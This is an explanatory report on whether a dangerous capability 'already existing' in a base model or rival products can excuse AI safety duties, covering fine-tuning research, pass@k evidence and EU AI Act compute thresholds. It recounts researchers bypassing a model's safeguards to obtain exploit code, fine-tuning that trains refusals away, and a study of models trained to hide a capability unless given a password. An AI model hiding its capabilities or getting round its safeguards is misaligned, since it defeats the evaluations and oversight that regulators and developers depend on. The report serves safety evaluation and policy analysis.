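# Pre-existing model capabilities and AI safety obligations

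## What does it mean to say that a dangerous capability was already there?

Laws and company policies on AI safety often tie duties to what a model can do. A developer whose model could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon may have to test it, report on it, guard it against theft or hold it back. The pre-existing capability defence is the argument that such a duty does not apply, or applies less, because the dangerous capability existed before. A company may point to the model it adapted or, if it trained its own, to rival products. The argument raises the factual question of whether something earlier could do the same thing, and the legal question of whether that would affect the duty. A company can be right about the facts and still owe the duty.

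### Models, modifications and roles

Most AI products start from a base model, a large model trained on broad data. Its developer or others use it to make later models and products. "Foundation model" and "general-purpose AI model" mean much the same, and Hacker and a co-author use all three terms interchangeably in *Computer Law & Security Review*. The usual measure of the effort put into a model is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it.

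Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data or tasks, usually with a much smaller dataset. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites work by Davidson and colleagues in which fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Even so, most of the post-training techniques in that work raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and many by more than a twentyfold increase would have.

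How much an outsider can change a model depends on how its developer released it. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters (the weights) of an open-weight model. Customers use a closed model through the developer's interface, where the developer may allow some fine-tuning but can monitor and limit it. Williams and colleagues note that open release permits deeper changes and leaves the original developer with less oversight of them. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models when they wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier ones. The maker of a modified version can point to the earlier model as the source of a dangerous capability.

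Most of the terms for roles come from the EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work or service, such as a hospital that reads scans with a diagnostic tool it bought. A downstream modifier is a company between the two that changes a model made by someone else. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, also distinguishes the integrator, which builds a model into a product and so becomes the provider of a system but not of the model. One company can hold several of these roles at once.

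Duties about dangerous model capabilities fall mostly on developers. Williams and colleagues call this a sensible starting point because the developers of base models generally have the resources and means to reduce risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) adds that the most advanced general-purpose models can pose threats through their underlying capabilities, whatever their intended use, which is why the AI Act sets duties by computing power and capability as well as by context of use. Deployers also have obligations. For high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Teichmann lists human oversight, staff training, monitoring, keeping logs for at least six months and following the provider's instructions. But these obligations concern how a system is used, and don't require a hospital, for example, to show that the model inside its diagnostic tool cannot help design a pathogen.

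So a deployer facing a question about dangerous capabilities should first ask whether it is still only a deployer. If it runs the model as supplied, it usually is, and has little need of the defence. If it has fine-tuned the model, it is a downstream modifier and may have become the provider of a new model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider "only in exceptional circumstances", which the Commission defines by the amount of compute the modification used.

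### Three claims that sound alike

The inheritance claim is that the capability was already in the base model. Downstream modifiers are the most likely to make this claim, which compares a model with its parent. "In the base model" can mean that the parent showed the capability by default, or that it would have done so under suitable prompting or light training (a latent capability), and each meaning requires different evidence. Safety training complicates the claim further. Suppose a developer has trained its model to refuse questions about chemical weapons, and another company trains the refusals away. The second company has added no knowledge of chemistry, so its inheritance claim is true, but it has made the model's existing knowledge available to everyone who asks.

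The availability claim is that other available models or tools can already do the same thing. It doesn't depend on which model was built from which, so the maker of a base model can use it as readily as a modifier can. It does depend on what "available" means (to whom, at what price, behind which safeguards) and on how closely the other tool's performance has to match. The claim can also become true later if a rival releases a comparable model, even though the original model hasn't changed. A parent model's capabilities, by contrast, are fixed once its training ends, even if testers discover them later.

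A company may also say that its own earlier model could do the same. This looks like inheritance if the new model descends from the old one, and like availability if the old one is still on sale, but here one company is responsible for both models. If it assessed the earlier model properly, the claim may spare it some duplicated testing. If it never did, it is using one omission to excuse another. In any case, the claim is of little use under EU guidance. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidelines, explains that when the original provider further develops a large training run, including by fine-tuning, the result is always treated as the same model. On that approach, if a company shows that an update continues an earlier model, the update falls under whatever duties already applied to that model.

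### An invented example: the security-testing firm

Suppose customers pay a firm to find security holes in their software before attackers do. The firm fine-tunes an open-weight model for this work, then measures the original and fine-tuned models on the same set of test tasks.

| | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | a further 2 × 10²³ FLOP (1%) |
| Success in one attempt | 10% | 50% |
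| Success within 100 attempts | 55% | not measured |

A critic can say that the capability is new because the model's success rate on a single try rose from one in ten to one in two after fine-tuning. The firm can answer that the capability was already there because the base model, given enough tries, solves 55% of the tasks, slightly more than the fine-tuned model solves in one try. Both statements are accurate, but the critic is describing how reliably the model succeeds on one try, while the firm is describing how many tasks the base model can solve when it gets many.

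Both sides' summaries leave out that the base model's ability must be very uneven across tasks. If it had the same independent 10% chance of solving every task on every attempt, it would solve practically all of them within a hundred attempts, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ is about 99.997%. Instead, it solved 55% of the tasks at least once and failed the other 45% on all hundred attempts.

We can't tell from the totals whether the fine-tuned model solves the *same* tasks as the base model. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the base model solves 55 at least once and the fine-tuned model solves 50 on its single attempt. The two groups must share at least 5 tasks (55 + 50 − 100) and may share as many as 50. If they share 50, fine-tuning has made existing successes dependable, and the firm's inheritance claim looks strong. But if they share only 5, the fine-tuned model has solved 45 tasks that the base model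 never did. The firm has neither compared the results task by task nor given the fine-tuned model its own hundred attempts, either of which would narrow this down.

An attacker with a private copy of the target software and an automatic way to check whether an attack works can make a hundred attempts and keep the one that succeeds. Against a live system, each failed attempt gives the defenders a chance to notice. The same 55% could therefore be a serious capability for one kind of attacker and close to useless for another.

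The firm would need figures for other models and tools to support an availability claim, and the table has none. The firm also can't cite an earlier model of its own, at least until it releases a second version.

### Where novelty enters a duty

Even when the facts are settled, the effect of the defence depends on what role novelty plays in the duty. Novelty may determine whether the duty applies at all, what the company has to assess, or how much risk the rule allows.

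Whether a duty applies can depend on whether there is a new model. Technology's Legal Edge, a law-firm blog, describes the EU approach. A modifier may become a provider if it makes a "significant change" to a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models), and the Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. The security-testing firm used 1%. It would probably escape a provider's duties without proving anything about what the base model could do, because the presumption depends on the size of the modification. Other triggers compare a model with its rivals, and Technology's Legal Edge also mentions whether a model's capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Under that kind of test, the availability claim can hurt a company's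 case, because showing that its model does only what the leading models do also shows that it matches them.

If the duty does apply, the company may have to assess the whole model or only its own change. In the EU, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, modifiers who become providers need only cover the modification in their documentation, copyright policy and summary of training data, but a modifier who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk must meet all the systemic-risk obligations. For the invented firm, a change-only assessment would look at the new training data and the rise from 10% to 50%. A whole-model assessment would also cover subjects the fine-tuning never touched, such as biology. A change-only rule in effect accepts the inheritance claim in advance, because it excludes whatever the base model could already do. Williams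 and colleagues suggest a middle option, in which a modifier could show that its version stays within the original developer's safety case (a structured argument that a model is acceptably safe).

A rule can set an absolute or a relative limit on risk. Under an absolute limit, a model that gives too much help to attackers needs safeguards regardless of what else exists, and the base model's 55% suggests that it may need them too. A relative limit applies to marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline, so the firm would subtract the 55%. A rule can also combine the two. Williams and colleagues propose regulating a modifier only where its changes raise existing risks to an unacceptable level or introduce new, unacceptable ones. Under their scheme, a modifier would not face regulation for a large increase that leaves risk at a tolerable level, or for an intolerable level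 that it did nothing to raise.

### The Fable 5 dispute

No court appears to have ruled on the defence as of October 2026. The defence came closest to being tested before a regulator in June 2026, when the AI company Anthropic made an availability claim to the US government.

Anthropic released two models on June 9. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive security work, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On June 12 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring US permission before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for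 everyone.

The company objected the same day. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the capability in the report as "widely available from other models", naming OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and complained that the government's letter gave no specifics. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. The tests covered competitors' models and several of Anthropic's own earlier ones, so the company was claiming both that the capability was available elsewhere and that its own earlier models already had it.

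The government lifted the controls on June 30 and, as far as is publicly known, neither accepted nor rejected either claim. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers), which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Ghaffary and Eastland reported in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the key was easing officials' worries about people circumventing the safeguards, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited the company's pledge to "proactively deter and address security risks". In the public statement quoted by Gokkoyun (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick spoke of working with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 but did not mention what other models could do.

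This is a weak precedent because the order rested on export-control powers whose use against access to AI models was legally doubtful, and the evidence for the availability claim came from the company that stood to gain from it. The claim was also narrow. Anthropic argued that the particular outputs in Amazon's report were unremarkable, but said in the same post that Mythos 5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. An official could accept all the test results and still worry that a way to bypass the safeguards for ordinary tasks might lead to a way to bypass them for exceptional ones. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed none of those exceptional capabilities.

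In response to the dispute, Anthropic has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The first of its four criteria, "capability gain", measures how far a bypass takes the user beyond existing tools, and the score is low if widely available tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same. Availability would then help determine how urgently a developer has to respond, along with the other three criteria: how many kinds of attack the bypass allows, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it.

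## Does fine-tuning create a capability or bring out one the base model had?

The most closely studied kind of fine-tuning mainly brings out capabilities the base model already had, though there are clear exceptions. A company making the inheritance claim therefore has to show which case its own model falls into. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, described fine-tuning as a cheap way to add capabilities to a model. They also reported disagreement over whether training a small model on a larger one's answers made it more capable or only made it seem so. Since then, researchers have mostly studied whether fine-tuning creates capabilities by counting how many attempts the base and fine-tuned versions of a model each need to complete a task.

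### Counting attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The hypothetical security-testing firm's base model had a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@100 of 55%.

A tester could estimate pass@3 by making three attempts and noting whether any worked, but the answer would vary a lot from one trial to the next. The standard method is to make a larger number of attempts (n), count the successes (c), and work out how often a random selection of k attempts would include at least one success:

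pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, so the fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts and 2 succeed. There are C(10, 3) = 120 ways to choose three attempts, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only failures. Pass@3 is then 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. A simpler estimate based on the observed 20% success rate, 1 − 0.8³, gives about 49%, but this method is too low on average. Testers calculate pass@k for each problem and then average over the test.

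If a model fails all n attempts, the formula gives zero for every k up to n, even if the model's true chance of success is small but above zero.

### Reinforcement training mostly makes existing successes dependable

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of further training that has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming. The model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, a program marks each answer right or wrong, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely.

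The team compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their reinforcement-trained versions on six mathematics benchmarks, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. Tests on coding and on problems with images showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests had usually been fine-tuned to some extent already.

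One training run shows the effect developing. The figures are for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on.

| | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's accuracy on a single attempt while slightly shrinking the set of problems it could solve at all.

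Yue and colleagues also compared the models task by task, which the hypothetical firm did not do. Of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of them among those 23. On a batch of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model 20, with 19 in common. The trained model therefore solved one programming problem that the base model did not, either because training made it solvable or because the base model was unlucky on it.

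A model can guess the right answer to a mathematics problem, which would inflate the score of any version given many attempts. To check for this, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The base model had solved 25 problems on which its accuracy was below 5%, and for 24 of them it had produced at least one sound line of reasoning. Guessing matters less in programming because code is very unlikely to pass every test by chance.

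Two later studies reach similar conclusions using different methods. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model got wrong by default before training and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) divides the gains of 20 released models on physics and mathematics problems into three parts. Some of the gain came from finishing, because the starting model had often run out of its text allowance before giving an answer. Some came from greater reliability on problems that both versions finished. Very little came from reach, meaning problems that the trained model solved and the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts. A model can fail eight times at a problem it is able to solve, so this test should overcount new abilities. Finding so few is therefore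 fairly strong evidence that the trained models inherited their abilities.

### When training adds something new

Evidence that fine-tuning can create a capability comes largely from tasks the base model had rarely or never seen. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu and colleagues argue that longer reinforcement training lets a model solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Such findings are hard to confirm in ordinary language models because nobody knows exactly what was in the original training data, so the base model may already have had a skill that looks new.

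Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial puzzle with fixed rules for replacing strings of letters with single letters. The model saw only single replacements, one after another. The researchers then gave it long strings to reduce to a target letter and limited how much text it could write. Solving the harder problems one replacement at a time would have exceeded the limit, so the model needed shortcuts that combined several replacements.

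The base model solved none of the 16 problems at either of the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement training, the model solved problems at those levels within 16 attempts. Because the researchers knew every rule of the puzzle, they could check each step, and they found that the trained model used valid shortcuts that had never appeared in its original training. They then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After some initial instruction, the model rarely solved the problems that needed shortcuts, even in 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement training, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 problems at each of four increasing levels of difficulty within 16 attempts. It also applied a shortcut that its training had never required, and did so correctly in seven out of nine circuits.

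A defender of the inheritance claim could reply, with some justification, that the base model knew every step and lacked only the space to write them down. But both versions had the same text limit, and only the fine-tuned one had learned to work within it. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that the base model supplies component skills, which later training combines into procedures. When they changed the original training so that the model saw reductions one at a time instead of in chains, the later training never reliably produced the shortcuts. The experiments that *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews also distinguish having component skills from being able to combine them.

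The distinction between having a capability and having its components could matter a good deal for dangerous capabilities. A base model might be able to spot a flaw in a program, and separately to write code that exploits a known flaw, but never find a flaw and then exploit it without help. If a company fine-tunes the model until it can, the base model had the components but not the capability. Counting the components as the capability would make it almost impossible to refute the claim that a fine-tuned model inherited a capability, because fine-tuning always builds on something the base model can already do.

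Fine-tuning may be more likely to create new skills on tasks that involve many steps and tool use than on single questions. *KARL* (2026) describes a model trained to search for information and answer questions from what it finds. After three rounds of training, its best score from two attempts exceeded the starting model's best from sixteen. This suggests that training added a skill, but sixteen attempts is far fewer than the 1,024 that Yue and colleagues allowed, and some base models in their study needed more than a hundred to overtake their trained versions.

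The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they appear to. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement training improved success within 128 attempts only when the original training had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Standard mathematics benchmarks don't meet the first condition, because models see a great deal of mathematics in their original training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement training raised a partly trained model's one-attempt and 32-attempt scores on GSM8K, as expected if the model still had much to learn.

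What a company trains on matters too. Yue and colleagues tested distillation, in which a model learns from worked solutions written by a stronger one. Their distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed well above its base model however many attempts each was given, so it had acquired something from the stronger model. This partly settles the disagreement that Chan and colleagues described, at least for training on full lines of reasoning. A firm that fine-tunes on a stronger model's solutions therefore has a much weaker claim to have inherited a capability from the base model than one that only rewards its own model's successes.

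### One success in a hundred attempts

Yue and colleagues chose pass@k at large k because it measures the limits of what a model can do, and they said explicitly that they weren't measuring practical usefulness. Someone who asks a base model the same question a hundred times still has to find the good answer among the hundred.

If a program can check the answers with little compute, as it can for an attacker with a private copy of the software, the base model is slower and costs more to run but is otherwise as useful for that task as the fine-tuned model. Without such a checker, the user has to choose among the answers. Taking the most frequent one works badly when the model often repeats the same mistake. If the correct answer appears in 10 of 100 attempts and a wrong one appears in 30, the user will pick the wrong one.

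Long tasks widen the gap between the base model and the fine-tuned one when a user can check only the final result. Suppose a task has ten independent steps, and the base model succeeds at each 10% of the time and the fine-tuned model 50%. A user who can check each step before moving on needs about 100 attempts with the base model and 20 with the fine-tuned one. A user who can check only the final result needs all ten steps to succeed in a single run. That happens about once in 1,000 runs for the fine-tuned model, but only once in ten billion for the base model, which makes the base model useless for the task.

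A checker closes the gap only if it works at the right points in the task and failed attempts take few resources and carry little risk. Software tasks other than attacks on live systems often meet both conditions. In chemistry or biology, checking an answer may mean running an experiment, which takes time and materials, and someone acting illegally also risks discovery. The same pair of scores could therefore support the claim that the base model already had a capability if the task is finding bugs in code, but undermine that claim if the task is laboratory work. A legal test based on whether a modified model behaves differently would also have to specify how many attempts count.

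### Capability and willingness

A low score can also mean that a model refused to answer. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes harmful capabilities from refusal. It defines harmful capabilities as a model's capacity to increase a user's ability to cause harm, and refusal as a model's failure to give an informative answer. Refusal may come from the model's own training or from a separate filter.

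An evaluation before mitigation tests a version of the model that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, to estimate what someone could do after getting past the safeguards or stealing the weights. An evaluation after mitigation tests how well the safeguards hold in the version that customers get. Bowen and colleagues conclude that a model with dangerous capabilities but strong safeguards may be suitable for restricted access through the developer's interface but not for the release of its weights. A model that complies with dangerous requests but can't do much to help may be safe to deploy for now, though its compliance is a warning that the developer's safeguards may not be adequate for the next, more capable model.

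To test whether a fine-tuned model inherited a capability from its base model, evaluators need to compare the two models before safety mitigations are applied to either. Suppose a base model scores 5% on a set of dangerous tasks and a fine-tuned version scores 50%. If the base model refused most of the tasks, the comparison can't show whether fine-tuning added any capability. The company that did the fine-tuning would need a version of the base model that doesn't refuse, and if the model is closed, perhaps only the original developer has one.

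Published results often leave it unclear whether fine-tuning created a capability or brought out one the base model had. Bowen and colleagues reviewed developers' reports and found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safety mitigations, and that outside evaluators mostly had access to the mitigated version. Meta described some of its cybersecurity tests as "without guardrails", yet the models still refused some requests. A modifier that cited such results as the base model's true level would understate the capability it inherited, and a regulator that relied on them could mistake fewer refusals for a new capability.

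Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the company doing it doesn't intend to. If that company correctly says the base model already had a harmful capability, it rebuts the charge that it taught the model that capability, but not the charge that it removed a protection.

### Knowledge that was never there

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that large models don't have at least a trace of every capability. If they did, every claim that a modified model inherited a capability would be true to some degree, which would benefit the people who modify models. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data from which they had filtered out documents related to biological threats. The filter first looked for listed technical terms. Its strictest version removed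 every document containing two or more of them, about 8% of the main training set. Another version passed some of the flagged documents to a small classifier for a further check.

To measure what was missing, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology and genetic engineering. The questions are harmless and serve as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. Multiple choice was a poor test of ignorance, because always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while guessing at random among four options would score 25%. The researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the answer options alone, which left 868. They also prepared 1,076 questions without showing the model the options together, and scored each answer by the probability the model gave it.

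On this second set the filtered models did no better than chance, though their general knowledge was about the same as the unfiltered model's. They also scored below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice questions. The filtered models substantially resisted further training on some 300 million tokens (word-sized pieces of text) about the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after it was learned.

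A company that trained one of these filtered models to answer the questions well couldn't plausibly say that the base model had known the answers. But the filtered models could still answer when given the relevant passage. If a company connected such a model to a search engine, the knowledge would come from outside and the ability to read it from the base model, so the claim that the capability was inherited would be partly true. The study is also narrower than its title suggests. It tested recall of facts in fairly small models, and someone planning an attack would need more than facts.

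### How much teaching did it take?

Pass@k measures what the base model produces without further training. Another approach is to measure how much training it takes to reach the higher score. If a tiny amount is enough, the capability was probably latent. In *Deep Ignorance*, it took a great deal of training.

Elizabeth Donoway and colleagues tested this in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) by limiting how many parameters they let fine-tuning change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions in a typical model, recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it. Such a small number of parameters can't hold much new knowledge, so the models must already have had most of what they needed for those tasks.

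A more general measure comes from Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They start from a model's loss on an example, which depends on the probability that the model gives to the right answer. A probability of 50% is a loss of 1 bit, 25% is 2 bits, and so on. Excess description length (EDL) adds up how much worse the model did on each training example, before learning from it, than the finished model does on new examples:

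EDL = Σ (loss on each training example before learning from it − final loss on new examples)

Two hypothetical models each train on 1,000 examples. Both start by giving the right answer a probability of 25% (2 bits) and end at about 71% (0.5 bits). The first reaches its final level after ten examples. Its excess over that level is 1.5 bits on each of those ten and zero afterwards, so its EDL is 15 bits. The second improves steadily over all 1,000 examples, with an average excess of 0.75 bits, so its EDL is about 750 bits. The two models would get the same scores on tests before and after training, but the difference in EDL suggests that training brought out a capability the first model already had and created a new one in the second.

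The experiments in *Bits That Count* support the idea that fine-tuning can bring out a capability the base model already had, though "reminded" is a loose word for this. Across several model families and kinds of task, eliciting an existing capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to the same level. Sometimes a single example was enough to elicit it.

The measure has weaknesses that a company could exploit. Material that appears rarely in the training data contributes little to the total, as Donoway and colleagues show with simple examples. A company could fine-tune a model on thousands of ordinary chemistry questions and a few dangerous ones, and report a low overall figure even though the model learned something new from the dangerous ones. A regulator would want the figure for the dangerous tasks alone, and would still have to decide how many bits count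 as teaching the model a new capability.

### What would prove inheritance

The company would first have to test both models on the dangerous tasks or close stand-ins, because most of the evidence above concerns mathematics and programming. Original training data is plentiful in those fields, and the findings may not carry over to subjects that developers have filtered out of the data. Both models should answer without refusing and have the same tools, the same text allowance and the same number of attempts, ideally hundreds. The company should report which tasks each model solved. If the base model solved nearly everything the fine-tuned model did, and someone has checked that its successes weren't lucky guesses, the company has shown that the base model already had the capability. It should also report both models' one-attempt scores, since a large gap between them means fine-tuning made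 the capability much easier to use.

If the base model fails on some tasks, the company can still try to show that the capability was latent. It could train a copy of the base model lightly on a few examples and see whether it then succeeds on those tasks. Developers use a similar method, with more training, to test the worst case before an open release. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proposes training the copy with random rewards instead. These rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement can't have come from the grading, although the model may still learn to make better use of the questions. The company should also disclose what data it used for fine-tuning. Solutions from a stronger model, or documents on a subject the base model had barely seen, would be evidence that the capability didn't come from the base model.

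Donoway and colleagues point out that if a capability is latent, people with few resources may be able to bring it out. A company that proves its fine-tuning added almost nothing also shows that the base model is nearly as dangerous as its own product, which may be unwelcome to whoever released the base model.

Showing that a base model lacks a capability is much harder than showing that it has one. If a model fails a task 1,024 times in a row, its true success rate is probably below about 0.3%, but at 0.3% a million attempts would still produce about 3,000 successes. That calculation also covers only one way of prompting the model. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have repeatedly found capabilities that earlier tests had missed, sometimes long after a model's release. To study this, they trained models to hide a capability unless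 the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover it without the password. Some standard methods worked and others didn't, so a tester who used only the ones that failed would have reported that the capability was absent.

*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) reports that models fail to learn some problems through reinforcement learning even though they occasionally solve them. An occasional success therefore doesn't guarantee that training could have made the capability reliable.

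One verified success proves that a base model could do a task, but repeated failures don't prove that it couldn't. Knowing what was in the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, is better evidence that a capability is absent than any behavioural test, though modifiers and regulators seldom have that information. The outcome of a close case therefore depends heavily on who has the burden of proof. A regulator could almost never prove that the base model lacked the capability, whereas a company could prove that the base model had it, provided that the claim is true and the company has access to a version that doesn't refuse the task.

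## When does EU law treat a modified model as a new one?

Applying EU law mostly doesn't require establishing what a base model could already do. Under the AI Act, a company's duties depend on whether it is the provider of a general-purpose model and whether that model ranks among the most advanced. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) rely mainly on training compute to decide both, because compute is far easier to measure than capability. A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

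The Commission's guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the Commission alone enforces this part of the Act, and it will do so according to its guidelines.

### Equalling the leading models is enough

The Act puts general-purpose models into two tiers. As a rough test, the European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Providers of such models must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model also carries systemic risk, the provider must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Publishing the weights does not exempt the provider.

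A model belongs in the upper tier if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission can also designate a model it considers equivalent. Because matching the most advanced models is enough, a provider that wants to stay out of the upper tier has to show that its own model is clearly behind them.

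The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model passes that threshold or the provider learns that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so notice may be due before training ends. The provider may argue in its notification that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk "due to its specific characteristics". It bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model is unfinished. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's design, training data and expected use of tools. Filing these arguments doesn't suspend the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts them and the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify it again.

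The standard for "most advanced" rises as the leading models improve, because the Commission says it will judge a model against the field at the time of notification, not against a fixed level of capability. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, object that GPT-4 could then have dropped out of the upper tier when GPT-4o appeared, although GPT-4 was no safer than before. They argue for a fairly stable level, partly because the Act's compute threshold is a fixed number. Under the Commission's approach, a provider can benefit when rivals' models overtake its own, though it rarely would under Hacker and Holweg's proposal. It is also unclear how a model already in the upper tier would leave it, since the guidelines describe a reassessment procedure only for models that the Commission has designated.

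A provider might concede that its model is among the most advanced but argue that the danger exists anyway, because rivals offer the same thing. The Commission doesn't discuss that argument, but the wording of the Act counts against it, since what rivals sell is hardly one of the model's "specific characteristics".

The Commission rejects the argument that a provider's safeguards remove the risk. In its view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. A filter that blocks requests for help with a cyberattack therefore helps the provider meet its duties but doesn't exempt it from them. The same applies to safeguards that the provider only plans to add.

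### The original developer cannot start afresh

For the company that trained it, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities. The lifecycle includes everything the company later does to the model or has others do on its behalf. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers distil, compress and merge models so often that it is hard to distinguish one model from the next.

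The developer must keep its documentation up to date and assess systemic risk continuously. If an update makes the model better at finding security holes, the developer has to assess the improvement even if an earlier version could find the same holes with more attempts. The April 2025 draft of the guidelines was less strict. According to Hacker and Holweg, it would have used the one-third test to distinguish a developer's new models from new versions of its existing ones. Orrick notes that the final text applies that test only to downstream companies.

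A developer's compute also adds up over a model's lifecycle, so whether the upper-tier duties apply can depend on who does the further training. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later uses another 2 × 10²⁴ to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the Act presumes systemic risk. If a different company does the same further training, it uses 22% of the original compute. That is less than a third, so on the compute test the company isn't a provider, and nobody has the upper-tier duties for the identical model.

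Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* explains that, under a rule in the draft, a modifier could have become subject to the systemic-risk duties if it knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, that the combined compute exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Hacker and Holweg supported the rule because it would stop companies from avoiding those duties by splitting development among themselves. The Commission left the rule out of the section on modifiers in the final guidelines.

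### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act recognises that fine-tuning can produce a new model but doesn't specify when the company that did it becomes the provider. According to the Commission, the company becomes the provider only if it significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Any one of these changes is enough, so a company that trains away a model's refusals could become the provider because of the change in systemic risk, even if every dangerous capability came from the original model.

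The Commission's "indicative criterion" for a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Developers often keep their compute figures secret, so the Commission also provides fallback thresholds for a modifier that cannot be expected to know the original model's figure and cannot estimate it.

| What the modifier knows about the original model | Compute above which it is expected to become a provider |
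|---|---|
| Its training compute, or enough to estimate it | One third of that compute |
| Compute unknown, but it is a systemic-risk model | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Compute unknown, and it is another general-purpose model | About 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

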